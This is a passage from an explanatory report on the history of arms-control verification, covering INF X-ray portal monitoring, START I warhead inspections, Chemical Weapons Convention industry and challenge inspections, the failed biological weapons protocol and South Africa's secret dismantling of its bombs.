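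### Twenty centimetres

The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. Their first stages looked alike, and both missiles travelled in sealed canisters of similar size and weight. The negotiators decided to distinguish them by the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

Inspectors could have distinguished the missiles by opening every canister, but this would also have given them a close look at every new SS-25. The treaty let the Americans choose only eight canisters a year to be opened. If, for example, 80 missiles left the factory in a year and one was an SS-20, the inspectors would have a one-in-ten chance of finding it. That might deter large-scale cheating, but the Americans wanted to check every missile.

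The monitors used CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a rail car. They first measured the car and the canister to confirm that it could hold a missile. A cable then pulled the car through a building, between an X-ray source and a detector. The monitors used the image to measure the length and diameter of the second stage without opening the canister. The missile could leave if the stage was 3.07 metres long, but a length of 2.87 metres meant that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty.

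The two lengths differed by 20 centimetres, so a measurement accurate to within 10 centimetres would have been enough, and the monitors did not need a detailed picture of the missile. Coe and Vaynman describe the X-ray as a way to identify a banned missile while revealing nothing more about a permitted one. They trace the method to Sandia, an American weapons laboratory that began studying factory monitoring after a Pentagon request in late 1983. Harahan, however, says Soviet negotiators proposed letting inspectors at Votkinsk use imaging devices. Both accounts can be true if the Soviets proposed the general method and the Americans supplied the machine.

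Moscow still worried that the machine would show too much. Soviet officials later accused the Americans of collecting images several centimetres larger than the rules allowed. The extra area might have shown parts of the missile that the Americans did not need to see to measure the second stage.

### The dispute of March 1990

The monitoring began in July 1988, but CargoScan was not working until March 1990. For about 20 months, American inspectors at the factory whose missiles most worried the United States had to rely on measuring shipments from the outside and occasionally opening one.

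In February 1990 the Americans declared the X-ray machine ready. Soviet officials disagreed and raised questions about safety, operating procedures and the storage of the magnetic tapes. They also worried about how X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel and what design details the images might reveal, according to *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* by Lifflander (2015), a former American inspector.

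On 1 March a rail car carrying a missile left the factory, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. Both sides agreed to keep it in a nearby inspection building while their governments talked. The factory faced fines for late delivery, and its managers asked, only half joking, whether the Americans would help pay.

On 9 March the Americans asked the Soviets to open the canister. The inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, which indicated an SS-25. The Soviets then sent it away without a scan, along with two other missiles. Secretary of State James Baker protested, and experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk working out new procedures. By the end of the month, the Americans were scanning missiles.

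An American newspaper column claimed that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on the inspectors. Lifflander, who was there, says that the guards had rifles, never pointed them at anyone, and put them on the floor while the inspectors tossed a toy football around. Washington classified the incident as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

During the dispute, the Soviets accepted opening the canister more readily than X-raying it, although opening it sounds more intrusive. Inspectors with flashlights saw the outside of the missile briefly. X-rays could show its interior, and American experts could keep the recordings and study them later.

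### What the inspections achieved

The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the May 1991 deadline, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. By the time inspections ended in 2001, the Americans had carried out 851 inspections and the Soviets and Russians 540, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001). The On-Site Inspection Agency had already counted 554 Soviet and Russian inspections by 1994, about half of them for portal monitoring, so the two sources presumably count that monitoring differently.

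The agency began work in February 1988 with about 40 military staff and a few civilians. By summer it had 120 people, but so many were travelling with inspection teams or supporting them in the field that headquarters sometimes had fewer than 15. Early plans had called for up to 400 people and an annual budget of more than $120 million.

In January 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* argued that on-site inspection was "oversold". Reagan and others had persuaded much of the public that earlier treaties were unverifiable, so the INF Treaty needed inspectors to look different. Later that year Lajoie acknowledged that a visit increased confidence only about the site his team had inspected.

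The treaty did not cover allies' missiles. East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria had some of the same shorter-range missiles as the Soviet Union, and West Germany had its own Pershings. These countries destroyed them voluntarily between 1991 and 2002, without INF inspectors.

### After the inspectors left

The right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001, although the ban on the missiles had no end date. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the ban, and the State Department repeated the charge in its compliance reports through 2017, as Russia Matters notes. The dispute was about the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile that the United States said could fly farther than the treaty's lower limit of 500 kilometres. Russia denied this and complained about American missile-defence launchers in Romania.

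An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) urged Russia to exhibit the missile and cited the joint nuclear test measurements of 1988 as a precedent. But the visitors in 1988 measured the disputed quantity, the yield of an explosion. Inspectors cannot directly measure a cruise missile's range by looking at it on the ground, a problem that also arose under SALT II. American officials had already concluded from other evidence that the missile could fly farther than the treaty allowed, and seeing its size might only have strengthened their case, so Russia had little to gain from showing it.

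The old inspections would probably not have prevented this dispute even if they had continued. They covered listed sites and a factory that assembled ballistic missiles, while the 9M729 was a cruise missile from a different company, Novator. In October 2018 the United States announced that it would withdraw from the treaty, which ended on 2 August 2019. Both sides' inspection rights under the treaty had expired 18 years earlier.

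## START I: counting warheads on missiles

START, which Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed on 31 July 1991, was harder to check than the INF Treaty. Once the Soviet Union had destroyed its SS-20s under the INF Treaty, American inspectors only had to find one to prove a violation. Under START, both countries kept thousands of warheads on missiles in service, so inspectors had to tell whether a missile carried ten warheads or eleven. The country being inspected still relied on that missile and did not want the inspectors to learn how it worked.

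In 1964 American officials were reluctant to let inspectors examine re-entry vehicles. Under START, the United States let foreign inspectors stand within five metres of the front of an American missile, but it could cover the front first.

### Counting by attribution

The treaty limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. The two sides calculated warhead totals by assigning an agreed number to each type of missile or bomber and multiplying it by the number deployed, rather than counting individual warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START* calls this an attribution rule. SALT II had used a similar method to decide which launchers counted as having MIRVs.

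For example, each Minuteman III missile counted as three warheads. In September 1990 the United States declared 1,500 warheads on these missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces* (1998), which means that it had 500 of them. Suppose the Air Force had then taken one warhead off 200 of the missiles:

| | Missiles | Warheads counted | Warheads carried |
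|---|---|---|---|
| Full load | 300 | 900 | 900 |
| One warhead removed | 200 | 600 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 1,500 | 1,300 |

The treaty would still have attributed 1,500 warheads to the United States. The country could have lowered that number only by formally declaring that those missiles carried fewer warheads, a step known as downloading. But a single Minuteman III with four warheads would have violated the treaty, even if the country's real total was far below the limit of 6,000.

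The counted and actual numbers of warheads eventually differed widely. In July 2009 the treaty's rules attributed more than 5,900 warheads to the United States, which had deployed fewer than 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. One reason is that an empty silo could still count as holding a missile. The rules often undercounted warheads on bombers. Each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, though the treaty let such a bomber carry up to 20.

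This system was inaccurate, but it made the inspectors' job easier. They only had to confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than the number assigned to its type, rather than establish exactly how many it carried.

### The types of inspection

START allowed twelve kinds of inspection and exhibition. The official American commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, divides them into short-notice and scheduled visits. Inspectors named the site of a scheduled visit in advance, but for a short-notice visit they announced only that they were coming and named the site after landing.

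| Type | What inspectors checked | Notice before landing | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline data | The first declarations | 16 hours | Once per site, within a 120-day period |
| Data update | Later declarations | 16 hours | 15 a year, shared with suspect-site visits |
| Suspect-site | Whether listed plants were secretly assembling mobile missiles | 16 hours | Part of the same 15 |
| Re-entry vehicle | The warheads on one missile | 16 hours | 10 a year |
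| Formerly declared facility | Whether a closed site had stayed closed | 16 hours | 3 a year |
| New facility | The first declaration for a new site | 16 hours | Once, within 60 days |
| Post-dispersal | Whether mobile missiles had returned from an exercise | 16 hours | 40 per cent of the bases involved, or one base if that was more |
| Conversion or elimination | The conversion or destruction of weapons | 72 hours | No yearly quota |
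| Close-out | Whether a site had closed | 72 hours | Once, within 60 days |
| Exhibitions (three kinds) | The dimensions and distinguishing features of missiles and bombers | 72 hours | At the start, then mainly for new types and versions |

The yearly quotas added up to 28 inspections. Neither side could use more than two inspections from any one quota at the same site in a year.

### From the airport to the missile

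The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, describes a warhead inspection almost hour by hour. For an American inspection of a Russian missile in a silo, a team of up to ten people in civilian clothes landed at an agreed airport, where Russian escorts examined its equipment. Between four and 24 hours after landing, the team leader named a base in writing. Within an hour Russia had to freeze the base, which meant that crews could not open any closed silo or start removing a missile or its front section from an open one. The escorts had nine hours to get the inspectors to the base.

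At the base, the escorts handed over a diagram showing every silo, and the team leader chose one. If the escorts said it was empty, the leader chose another and could send up to four inspectors to look inside the first. If the inspectors found a missile there, the team could count its warheads too, without using another of its ten yearly inspections.

Russia therefore had at least 20 hours' warning that inspectors were coming, but it had to freeze the base they chose within an hour of learning which one it was. To hide a violation, crews would have had to correct every overloaded missile at that base within that hour, or start correcting missiles across the country as soon as the Americans announced their flight.

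The escorts had up to eight hours to drive the inspectors to the silo. Many silos look alike from the ground, so the inspectors checked the silo's coordinates with a satellite receiver. They then watched its rim, normally from within 50 metres, while the crew opened the door. From then until the front section had been removed or was ready for viewing, the escorts had to show that no vehicle or container leaving the area held a re-entry vehicle.

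The U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections* let the crew prepare the front section out of the inspectors' sight, in the silo, in a vehicle or at a separate site. At a separate site, the inspectors first searched the room for other re-entry vehicles and then watched or sealed the exits. The crew removed the shroud, the casing over the warheads, and could put hard or soft covers over the re-entry vehicles and the platform that held them. The inspectors looked at the covers beforehand and could measure the hard ones, presumably to make sure that none could hide two re-entry vehicles.

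The inspectors then had up to 15 minutes to view the front section from a place the escorts chose, no more than five metres away. They counted the covered objects they could see. For a missile type counted as carrying ten warheads, they checked that there were no more than ten objects.

If the inspectors saw eleven objects, the escorts might say that one was not a re-entry vehicle, but they had to prove it to the inspectors' satisfaction. The Federation of American Scientists notes that showing the object gave off no radiation was not enough, because the treaty's definition of a re-entry vehicle did not require a nuclear weapon inside. If the escorts failed, the result was an "ambiguity". Inspectors could not use cameras themselves, but they could ask an escort to take two instant photographs, one for each side. The photographs went into a report that both sides signed, and the host could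 add comments. The report had to give facts without conclusions, because the United States insisted that governments, not inspectors in the field, should judge compliance.

Ten missiles a year is a small sample. If one Russian missile in ten had carried an extra warhead, ten random inspections would have had about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and three years of inspections would have had about a 96 per cent chance. If only one missile in a hundred had carried an extra warhead, a year's inspections would have had about a 10 per cent chance.

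The covers were probably a bigger weakness. The treaty required that they not hamper the count, but a cover loose enough to hide the shape of a re-entry vehicle can also make it hard to see how many vehicles are under it. In a 2005 compliance report, the American government complained that Russian covers had sometimes caused this problem.

### Counting missiles at the factory

Inspectors at the bases could not tell how many mobile missiles a country was building, so START continued the portal monitoring begun under the INF Treaty. Monitors now counted the mobile missiles leaving a factory, instead of only looking for banned ones.

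The Americans stayed at Votkinsk and gained the right to monitor a plant at Pavlohrad, in Ukraine, that assembled the SS-24. The Soviet Union gained the same right at a plant in Promontory, Utah, that made the first stage of the American MX, because START treated the MX as a mobile missile for monitoring purposes even though it sat in silos.

The host had to fence the plant. Anything large enough to be or contain a mobile missile had to leave through one gate, which could have no more than one railway line running through it. The plant could also have two other road exits, which the monitors could watch, and four pedestrian exits too narrow for a missile. As under the INF Treaty, up to 30 monitors checked what came out but could not go in.

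Each mobile missile had a serial number, so the two sides could keep a running count. Suppose Russia declared 300 mobile missiles, 40 more left the factory, and it launched or destroyed 30. It should have had 310 left. If inspectors found a missile with an unlisted number, they would have evidence of cheating. The count could not include missiles that a country had built and hidden before monitoring began.

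Resident monitors worried counter-intelligence officials more than visiting inspectors did, because they stayed longer and moved around more freely. A host could therefore reject a proposed monitor for any reason, but could reject a proposed inspector only over a criminal charge, a criminal conviction or an earlier expulsion.

### A short list of suspect sites

START allowed "suspect-site inspections" only at plants on an agreed list, so they were not challenge inspections, though the name suggests it. If a government suspected that its rival was assembling missiles anywhere else, it had to raise the matter in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, START's forum for such disputes. The other side could then allow a "special access visit", but the treaty did not oblige it to. The INF Treaty also gave inspectors no right to visit unlisted sites.

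Even at the listed plants, the two governments had trouble putting into words what inspectors should look for. The Americans wanted them to search for rocket motors as well as complete missiles, since a country could ship motors to a hidden plant and finish the missiles there. The Soviet negotiators agreed, but said that for political reasons this could not be written plainly into the treaty, which did not limit motors. Under the treaty, inspectors therefore look for any item whose length is at least an "agreed percentage" of the length of a missile's first stage. The treaty doesn't give the percentage, but an annex lists the dimensions inspectors should use.

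### Four successor states

The Soviet Union was already letting Americans into its missile bases when it signed START. It broke up five months later, leaving its strategic weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In May 1992 these four countries and the United States signed the Lisbon Protocol, which made all five parties to START. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to send their warheads to Russia and had done so by 1996, according to the Arms Control Association.

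Belarus and Kazakhstan ratified START quickly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that Ukrainian politicians argued for more than two years about what to do with the weapons, and that the United States and Russia rejected Ukraine's first ratification resolution. START entered into force on 5 December 1994, more than three years after the signing. Before then, the countries exchanged data and inspected examples of each other's missiles.

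Inspections probably carried little military risk for Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, because they were giving up the weapons that inspectors came to see. The United States also helped them destroy their missiles and bombers. Russia had more to protect because it was keeping a large nuclear force.

Baseline inspections ran from late February to late June 1995. At a Pentagon briefing, Brigadier General Gregory Govan of the On-Site Inspection Agency said that American teams would visit 65 sites in the four successor states, and that teams from those states would visit 38 sites in the United States. The parties completed their reductions by the 5 December 2001 deadline and stayed within the limits for another eight years, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*.

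### The Moscow Treaty

The 2002 Moscow Treaty limited deployed strategic warheads but had no inspections of its own. Mayhew and colleagues report an understanding that the United States and Russia would rely on START's inspections.

But START's inspectors checked a different number from the one the Moscow Treaty limited. Suppose a Russian missile counted as ten warheads under START but carried six. START inspectors only had to confirm that it carried no more than ten, whereas checking compliance with the Moscow Treaty would have meant confirming that it carried six. Inspectors might well have been able to count the six, but they looked at only ten missiles a year, too few to confirm a national total.

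As START's expiry approached, both governments wanted to keep some of its inspections but make them simpler and cheaper. The Congressional Research Service reports that President George W. Bush's administration proposed attaching some of START's monitoring rules to a modified Moscow Treaty, while Russia wanted a new treaty with detailed limits. President Obama agreed in 2009 to negotiate one, but the two sides had not finished when START expired on 5 December. The Moscow Treaty stayed in force, but for the next 14 months neither country had the right to inspect the other's strategic missiles.

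## The Chemical Weapons Convention: inspecting private industry

The factories that inspectors watched under the INF Treaty and START were all in the missile business. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments began signing in January 1993, sends inspectors to private companies that make ink, plastics, pesticides and medicines and have never made a weapon. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries by the end of August 2025, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).

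The convention bans chemical weapons and requires countries that have them to destroy them. But a government could make new ones with chemicals from ordinary factories. Companies make plastics with phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, and thiodiglycol is an ingredient of both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. The convention therefore defines chemical weapons partly by purpose. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient of one, counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use and its type and quantity fit that use. Inspectors cannot observe intentions, so they check quantities, equipment and records.

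### Schedules and thresholds

The convention lists the most worrying chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers those with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses but companies do not make them in large commercial quantities, while Schedule 3 chemicals are major industrial products. A fourth class covers plants that make other organic chemicals, because their equipment might also make weapons.

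| Class | Declare above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) | Minimum notice | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g | 100 g | 24 hours (72 for the first visit) | Set for each plant |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
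| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The Schedule 1 figures cover research and medical work. Separate rules also let governments make small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals to test gas masks and other protection.

Some plants are large enough that governments must declare them but too small for routine inspection, such as a factory that makes 100 tonnes of phosgene a year. Schedule 2 thresholds also apply to companies that only process or use a chemical on that schedule, so the rules cover customers as well as manufacturers.

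The treaty text, which OPCW publishes, also limits how often inspectors can come. Each Schedule 2, Schedule 3 or fourth-class site can receive at most two routine inspections a year under the rules for its class. For Schedule 3 and fourth-class sites combined, a country accepts at most three inspections a year plus 5 per cent of the number of such sites it has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites would accept up to eight a year.

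Inspectors visit most plants very rarely. In 2024 the OPCW inspected 42 of 229 eligible Schedule 2 sites, 10 of 374 Schedule 3 sites and 137 of 4,441 sites in the fourth class (OPCW, 2025). At that rate, a Schedule 2 site would wait about five and a half years between inspections on average, and a site in the fourth class about 32 years. The fourth class is probably the weakest part of the system, because some of these plants are built to switch from one product to another.

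### A visit to an ink factory

Suppose a company's plant uses 60 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make ink. Thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2 and its inspection threshold is 10 tonnes a year, so the plant can be inspected. Each year the company's government tells the OPCW how much the plant used, what for, and how much the company expects to use next year.

The OPCW chooses a date the company cannot predict and tells the government at least 48 hours before the inspectors reach the plant. The government provides escorts. In the United States, the Commerce Department leads, hosts and escorts these visits under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*. In India, the national authority, NACWC, sends escorts ahead to help the plant prepare. They also protect the company's confidential information and clear up misunderstandings.

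The visit begins with a briefing, in which the plant's staff describe their work and can point out anything they consider sensitive. The inspectors then follow the thiodiglycol through the plant. They can look at the truck delivery area, the storage tanks, the pipes and flow meters, the control equipment and the waste area. *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention in Accordance with Article VI*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, also lists the reaction vessels, but only their outside.

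The inspectors also check the books. If the plant started the year with 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol, bought 62 and finished with 4, it should have used 63. If its production records account for only 60, the inspectors will ask where the other three went. The company might have spilled some or thrown away a bad batch, in which case its waste records should show it.

Inspectors may take samples to look for listed chemicals that the company did not declare. They compare the results with a database of known chemicals, so they can recognize a banned substance without identifying everything else in the sample. The X-ray machine at Votkinsk protected Soviet missile designs in a similar way. But sampling is uncommon, and the OPCW did it in only six of its 200 industry inspections in 2024 and in none in 2021 or 2022.

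Inspections last no more than 96 hours unless both sides agree to an extension. The inspectors' report can contain only facts relevant to the convention. In 2024, 108 of the 200 inspections ended with a recommendation to add information to a declaration, and 11 raised issues that needed further attention. The inspectors recorded no uncertainties. Because of mistakes in declarations, they arrived three times at plants that were not subject to inspection.

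Mistakes are also common in trade records. Exporting and importing countries both report transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, so the OPCW can compare the two figures. In 2023, the figures did not match for 567 of the 807 transfers large enough to declare. Most of these mismatches are presumably clerical errors, but a real diversion would be harder to notice among so many.

### The American proposal of 1984

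Routine inspections cover only declared plants. The harder question in the Geneva negotiations was what to do about a suspicious undeclared site.

The Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in principle but wanted it to be voluntary. In early 1984, American officials argued about how much access to demand. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Defense Department wanted "unimpeded" inspection of all military and government-owned facilities. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected that any country could then enter secret American sites unrelated to chemical weapons just by making a complaint. They did not think the United States should propose inspections it could not accept itself.

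The Defense Department largely won. In April 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented an American draft treaty in Geneva that would have opened government facilities to inspection at short notice, without a right of refusal. Soviet diplomats complained that this was one-sided, because the Soviet government owned every factory in the country while most American chemical plants were private.

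In August 1987 Shevardnadze announced that Moscow would accept mandatory challenge inspections. American officials now had to take the risks of their own proposal seriously, as they were doing that same month in the INF talks. In July 1991 the United States, with Britain, Australia and Japan, proposed a milder procedure that gave the host more time and more ways to protect its secrets.

The compromise was managed access, under which the host has to let inspectors in but can negotiate what they see. British officials had developed much of it by staging practice inspections at their own military sites, where they found that a host could usually answer an inspector's question without showing everything in the room. Under the final rules, the host may remove papers from desks, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals. It may also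 ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings to visit and, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to a room.

The host must then make every reasonable effort to show that what it has hidden is innocent. For example, it could lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. A size limit like the one in CFE would be useless for chemicals, since even a small container can hold incriminating evidence. The chemical negotiators relied on bargaining at the site instead.

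### Why chemical companies helped

FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* lists American companies' main worries about the treaty as the loss of trade secrets, legal liability, effects on trade and the cost of compliance. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade group, nevertheless advised the negotiators for years and lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty.

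The chemical industry cooperated partly because it did not want the public to associate it with gas attacks. Iraq had used chemical weapons during much of its war with Iran in the 1980s, and had made them with equipment and ingredients from foreign companies. Governments were also tightening export controls, so companies faced new rules with or without a treaty. By taking part, they could influence the thresholds and the inspection procedures.

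Chemical companies could find out what an inspection was like before agreeing to it. From the late 1980s, the American, Soviet, British and other governments held trial inspections at working chemical plants. The trials showed that inspectors could check a plant largely by comparing its equipment and records with its declaration. They also showed which records and samples could reveal commercial secrets, so negotiators could write rules about them.

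The convention's annex on confidentiality contains many of these protections. Inspectors may ask only for information they need and may not record anything irrelevant that they happen to see. They sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the OPCW, but their duty not to disclose confidential information has no end date. Sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked up at the plant. If an OPCW employee leaks a secret, the organization can discipline the employee and, in serious cases, waive the employee's legal immunity, but it accepts no liability, so the company cannot claim damages from it.

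Schedule 2 plants also normally get a facility agreement, which the government and the OPCW conclude within 90 days of the first inspection. It sets out which areas inspectors can enter on later visits and how they will handle samples, records and instruments, so the company knows roughly what to expect.

The last benefit was avoiding a trade ban. Three years after the convention took effect, its members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries that had not joined. If the Senate had rejected the treaty, the ban would have applied to American companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a lobby group then campaigning for ratification, estimated that this would put up to $600 million in annual sales at risk. The ban helps to explain why the industry pressed for ratification in 1997, though not why it had cooperated in the early 1980s.

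### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or undeclared, in another member's territory. The request must name the site, describe the suspected violation and include supporting information. It goes to the OPCW's director-general and its Executive Council, a committee of 41 member governments.

The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all Council members (31 votes) decide to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

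The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the rest. For an undeclared site, the latest times are as follows:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before landing | The director-general tells the host which site the inspectors will visit |
| Landing | The inspectors arrive at an agreed airport or border crossing |
| 12 hours after landing | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
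| 24 hours | The host accepts the boundary in the request or proposes a different one |
| 36 hours | The host brings the inspectors to the boundary, where they start watching the exits |
| 108 hours | The host lets the inspectors in |
| 84 hours after access begins | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

The host's alternative boundary must contain the whole area in the request, so it can keep the inspectors farther away at first but cannot exclude a building from the inspection. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's boundary stands. During the dispute, the inspectors can take air, soil and waste-water samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary. They can also inspect departing vehicles under managed access, but they cannot search people or private cars on the way out.

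The director-general picks the team, which cannot include citizens of either the accusing or the accused country. The accuser may send an observer, but the host can refuse to admit one. The final report describes what the inspectors found and how well the host cooperated.

A guilty government would have some time to prepare. If the director-general gives the minimum notice, 24 hours could pass before anyone has to record what leaves the site, and the government may keep that record itself until the inspectors arrive. It could then delay entry for several more days. Under START, a missile base had only an hour to freeze movements once inspectors had named it. The longer delay matters less for a large chemical plant, where traces can remain in pipes and soil, than for a few drums of chemicals in a warehouse.

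### Why no government has asked for one

By August 2025, 28 years after the convention came into force, no state had requested a challenge inspection. Syria seemed the obvious case for one. It joined in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons Syria declared, including more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. But the OPCW could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and it found that Syrian forces had continued to use chemical weapons.

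Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that governments do not request challenge inspections when a great power supports the violator. This fits Syria, which had Russia's support. However, Russia had no veto in The Hague and would have needed 31 votes to stop a request. If Russia deterred any government from requesting an inspection, it did so through the trouble it could cause elsewhere.

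Governments also had other ways to send people to Syria. The OPCW set up a team to question Syrian officials about their declaration and a separate mission to investigate reported attacks. A challenge inspection would have added the right to enter any site, but during the civil war the inspectors would still have depended on the Syrian government for their safety.

The procedure has drawbacks for an accuser in any case. Presenting its evidence may reveal how it spies on the other country, the problem Perry described in 1977. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused country has moved the drums, that country can claim that they have cleared it. The Executive Council then considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and can consider whether it should pay some of the costs. A government that is fairly sure of its suspicions may prefer to state them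 publicly or raise them in private.

Nobody can tell how many violations the unused right to request a challenge inspection has deterred. The OPCW holds regular exercises to keep its staff ready, but each year without a request probably makes the first request look like a more serious accusation.

### Exceptions in American law

The convention allows for constitutional limits on searches. American negotiators needed this provision because the Fourth Amendment protects private property from unreasonable searches. Congress then added further limits. When the Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, it attached 28 conditions, one of which forbids anyone to take samples collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory. The 1998 implementing law provides for warrants when a plant's owner does not consent to an inspection, and it lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten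 national security.

The sampling condition makes little difference at Schedule 3 plants and those in the fourth class, where the treaty already requires the host's consent before a sample goes to an outside laboratory. It matters more for Schedule 2 plants and challenge inspections. Senators wanted to protect trade secrets, but the OPCW relies on approved laboratories in many countries so that no government has to trust an analysis done only by the country under suspicion.

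The president's power to refuse an inspection is a more serious problem, because the convention gives the host country no such right. A president who used it would break the treaty, even though American law allows the refusal. Other governments could cite that law to justify keeping inspectors out. The officials who opposed unlimited inspection in 1984 had warned against obligations the United States might not be willing to meet, and Congress partly confirmed their warning.

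### Stockpiles and the budget for inspections

The convention has done best at eliminating declared weapons. Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States finished destroying the last of them in July 2023. (OPCW reports don't name one of the eight, at its request.) Fourteen countries declared 97 former production facilities. They have destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to peaceful use. The OPCW had carried out 3,518 inspections of weapons and related sites by August 2025.

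The convention has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed.

Industry inspections are a larger part of the OPCW's work now that the declared stockpiles are gone, but there are fewer of them than before. The organization carried out 241 a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to 82 in 2020, during the pandemic, and had recovered only to 200 by 2024. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (March 2026) called for a return to 241. Even that would be fewer than one inspection a year for every 20 eligible sites.

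### The biological protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add some. The 2001 draft, which borrowed from the chemical treaty, would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and production plants, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that it would endanger commercial secrets and the country's defences against biological attack without catching cheats. A year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections*, it had seemed inevitable that nearly every future arms control agreement would include inspections.

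Drug and biotechnology companies, like chemical companies, use equipment that could also make weapons. But the main American drug manufacturers' association opposed routine visits to its members' plants. Sampling was a greater threat to these companies than to chemical companies, because a few cells can contain a valuable microbe that took years to develop. Chemical inspectors can limit a test to listed substances. Managed access could have limited biological tests in a similar way, but companies would still have had to trust the inspectors with the cells.

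Inspectors would also have learned less. The chemical rules rely on quantities, and a company needs a good reason to have several tonnes of a mustard-gas ingredient. Bacteria multiply, so a government could keep a tiny amount and grow more later, which makes a threshold in kilograms nearly useless. Many dangerous microbes also occur in nature, so finding one in a laboratory would not by itself prove a violation.

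Industry was probably not the decisive obstacle, though. The United States had already opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect its own biodefence work, according to a history of the Soviet germ-weapons programme that Coe and Vaynman cite. It did so even though the discovery of an enormous secret Soviet programme had given it an unusually strong reason to want inspectors in Russia. In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to use visits to settle doubts about Russian compliance, but the visits stopped within a few years, after disputes over access to military sites.

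## South Africa and Iraq: broad access volunteered and imposed

In the early 1990s inspectors could search almost anywhere in South Africa and Iraq. South Africa gave this access voluntarily, and in September 1991 it agreed to open all its nuclear material to the IAEA. Iraq had to accept inspectors after losing a war. That same September, inspectors in Baghdad spent several days in a car park because they refused to give back Iraqi documents they had seized. South Africa persuaded other governments that it had disarmed. Iraq did not, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

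### Six bombs dismantled in secret

South Africa's government approved a small nuclear weapons programme in 1974. By November 1989 it had six complete bombs and parts of a seventh. They used the simplest design, in which a gun fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another.

F. W. de Klerk, who became president in September 1989, decided to give up South Africa's nuclear weapons. Stumpf (1995), who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that dismantled the bombs, says the threat on the country's borders had eased and the weapons were becoming a liability. South Africa also wanted to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all members except five recognized nuclear powers promise not to have nuclear weapons.

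Technicians began taking the bombs apart in July 1990, and South Africa joined the treaty on 10 July 1991. The last of the bombs' uranium went back to the Atomic Energy Corporation on the night of 5 September. Ten days later the government signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which required it to declare all its nuclear material but not to explain what the material had been for.

The government therefore said nothing about the bombs. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, Stumpf said officials feared an earlier disclosure would bring confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. He also thought political strife at home had made it hard to admit to the programme.

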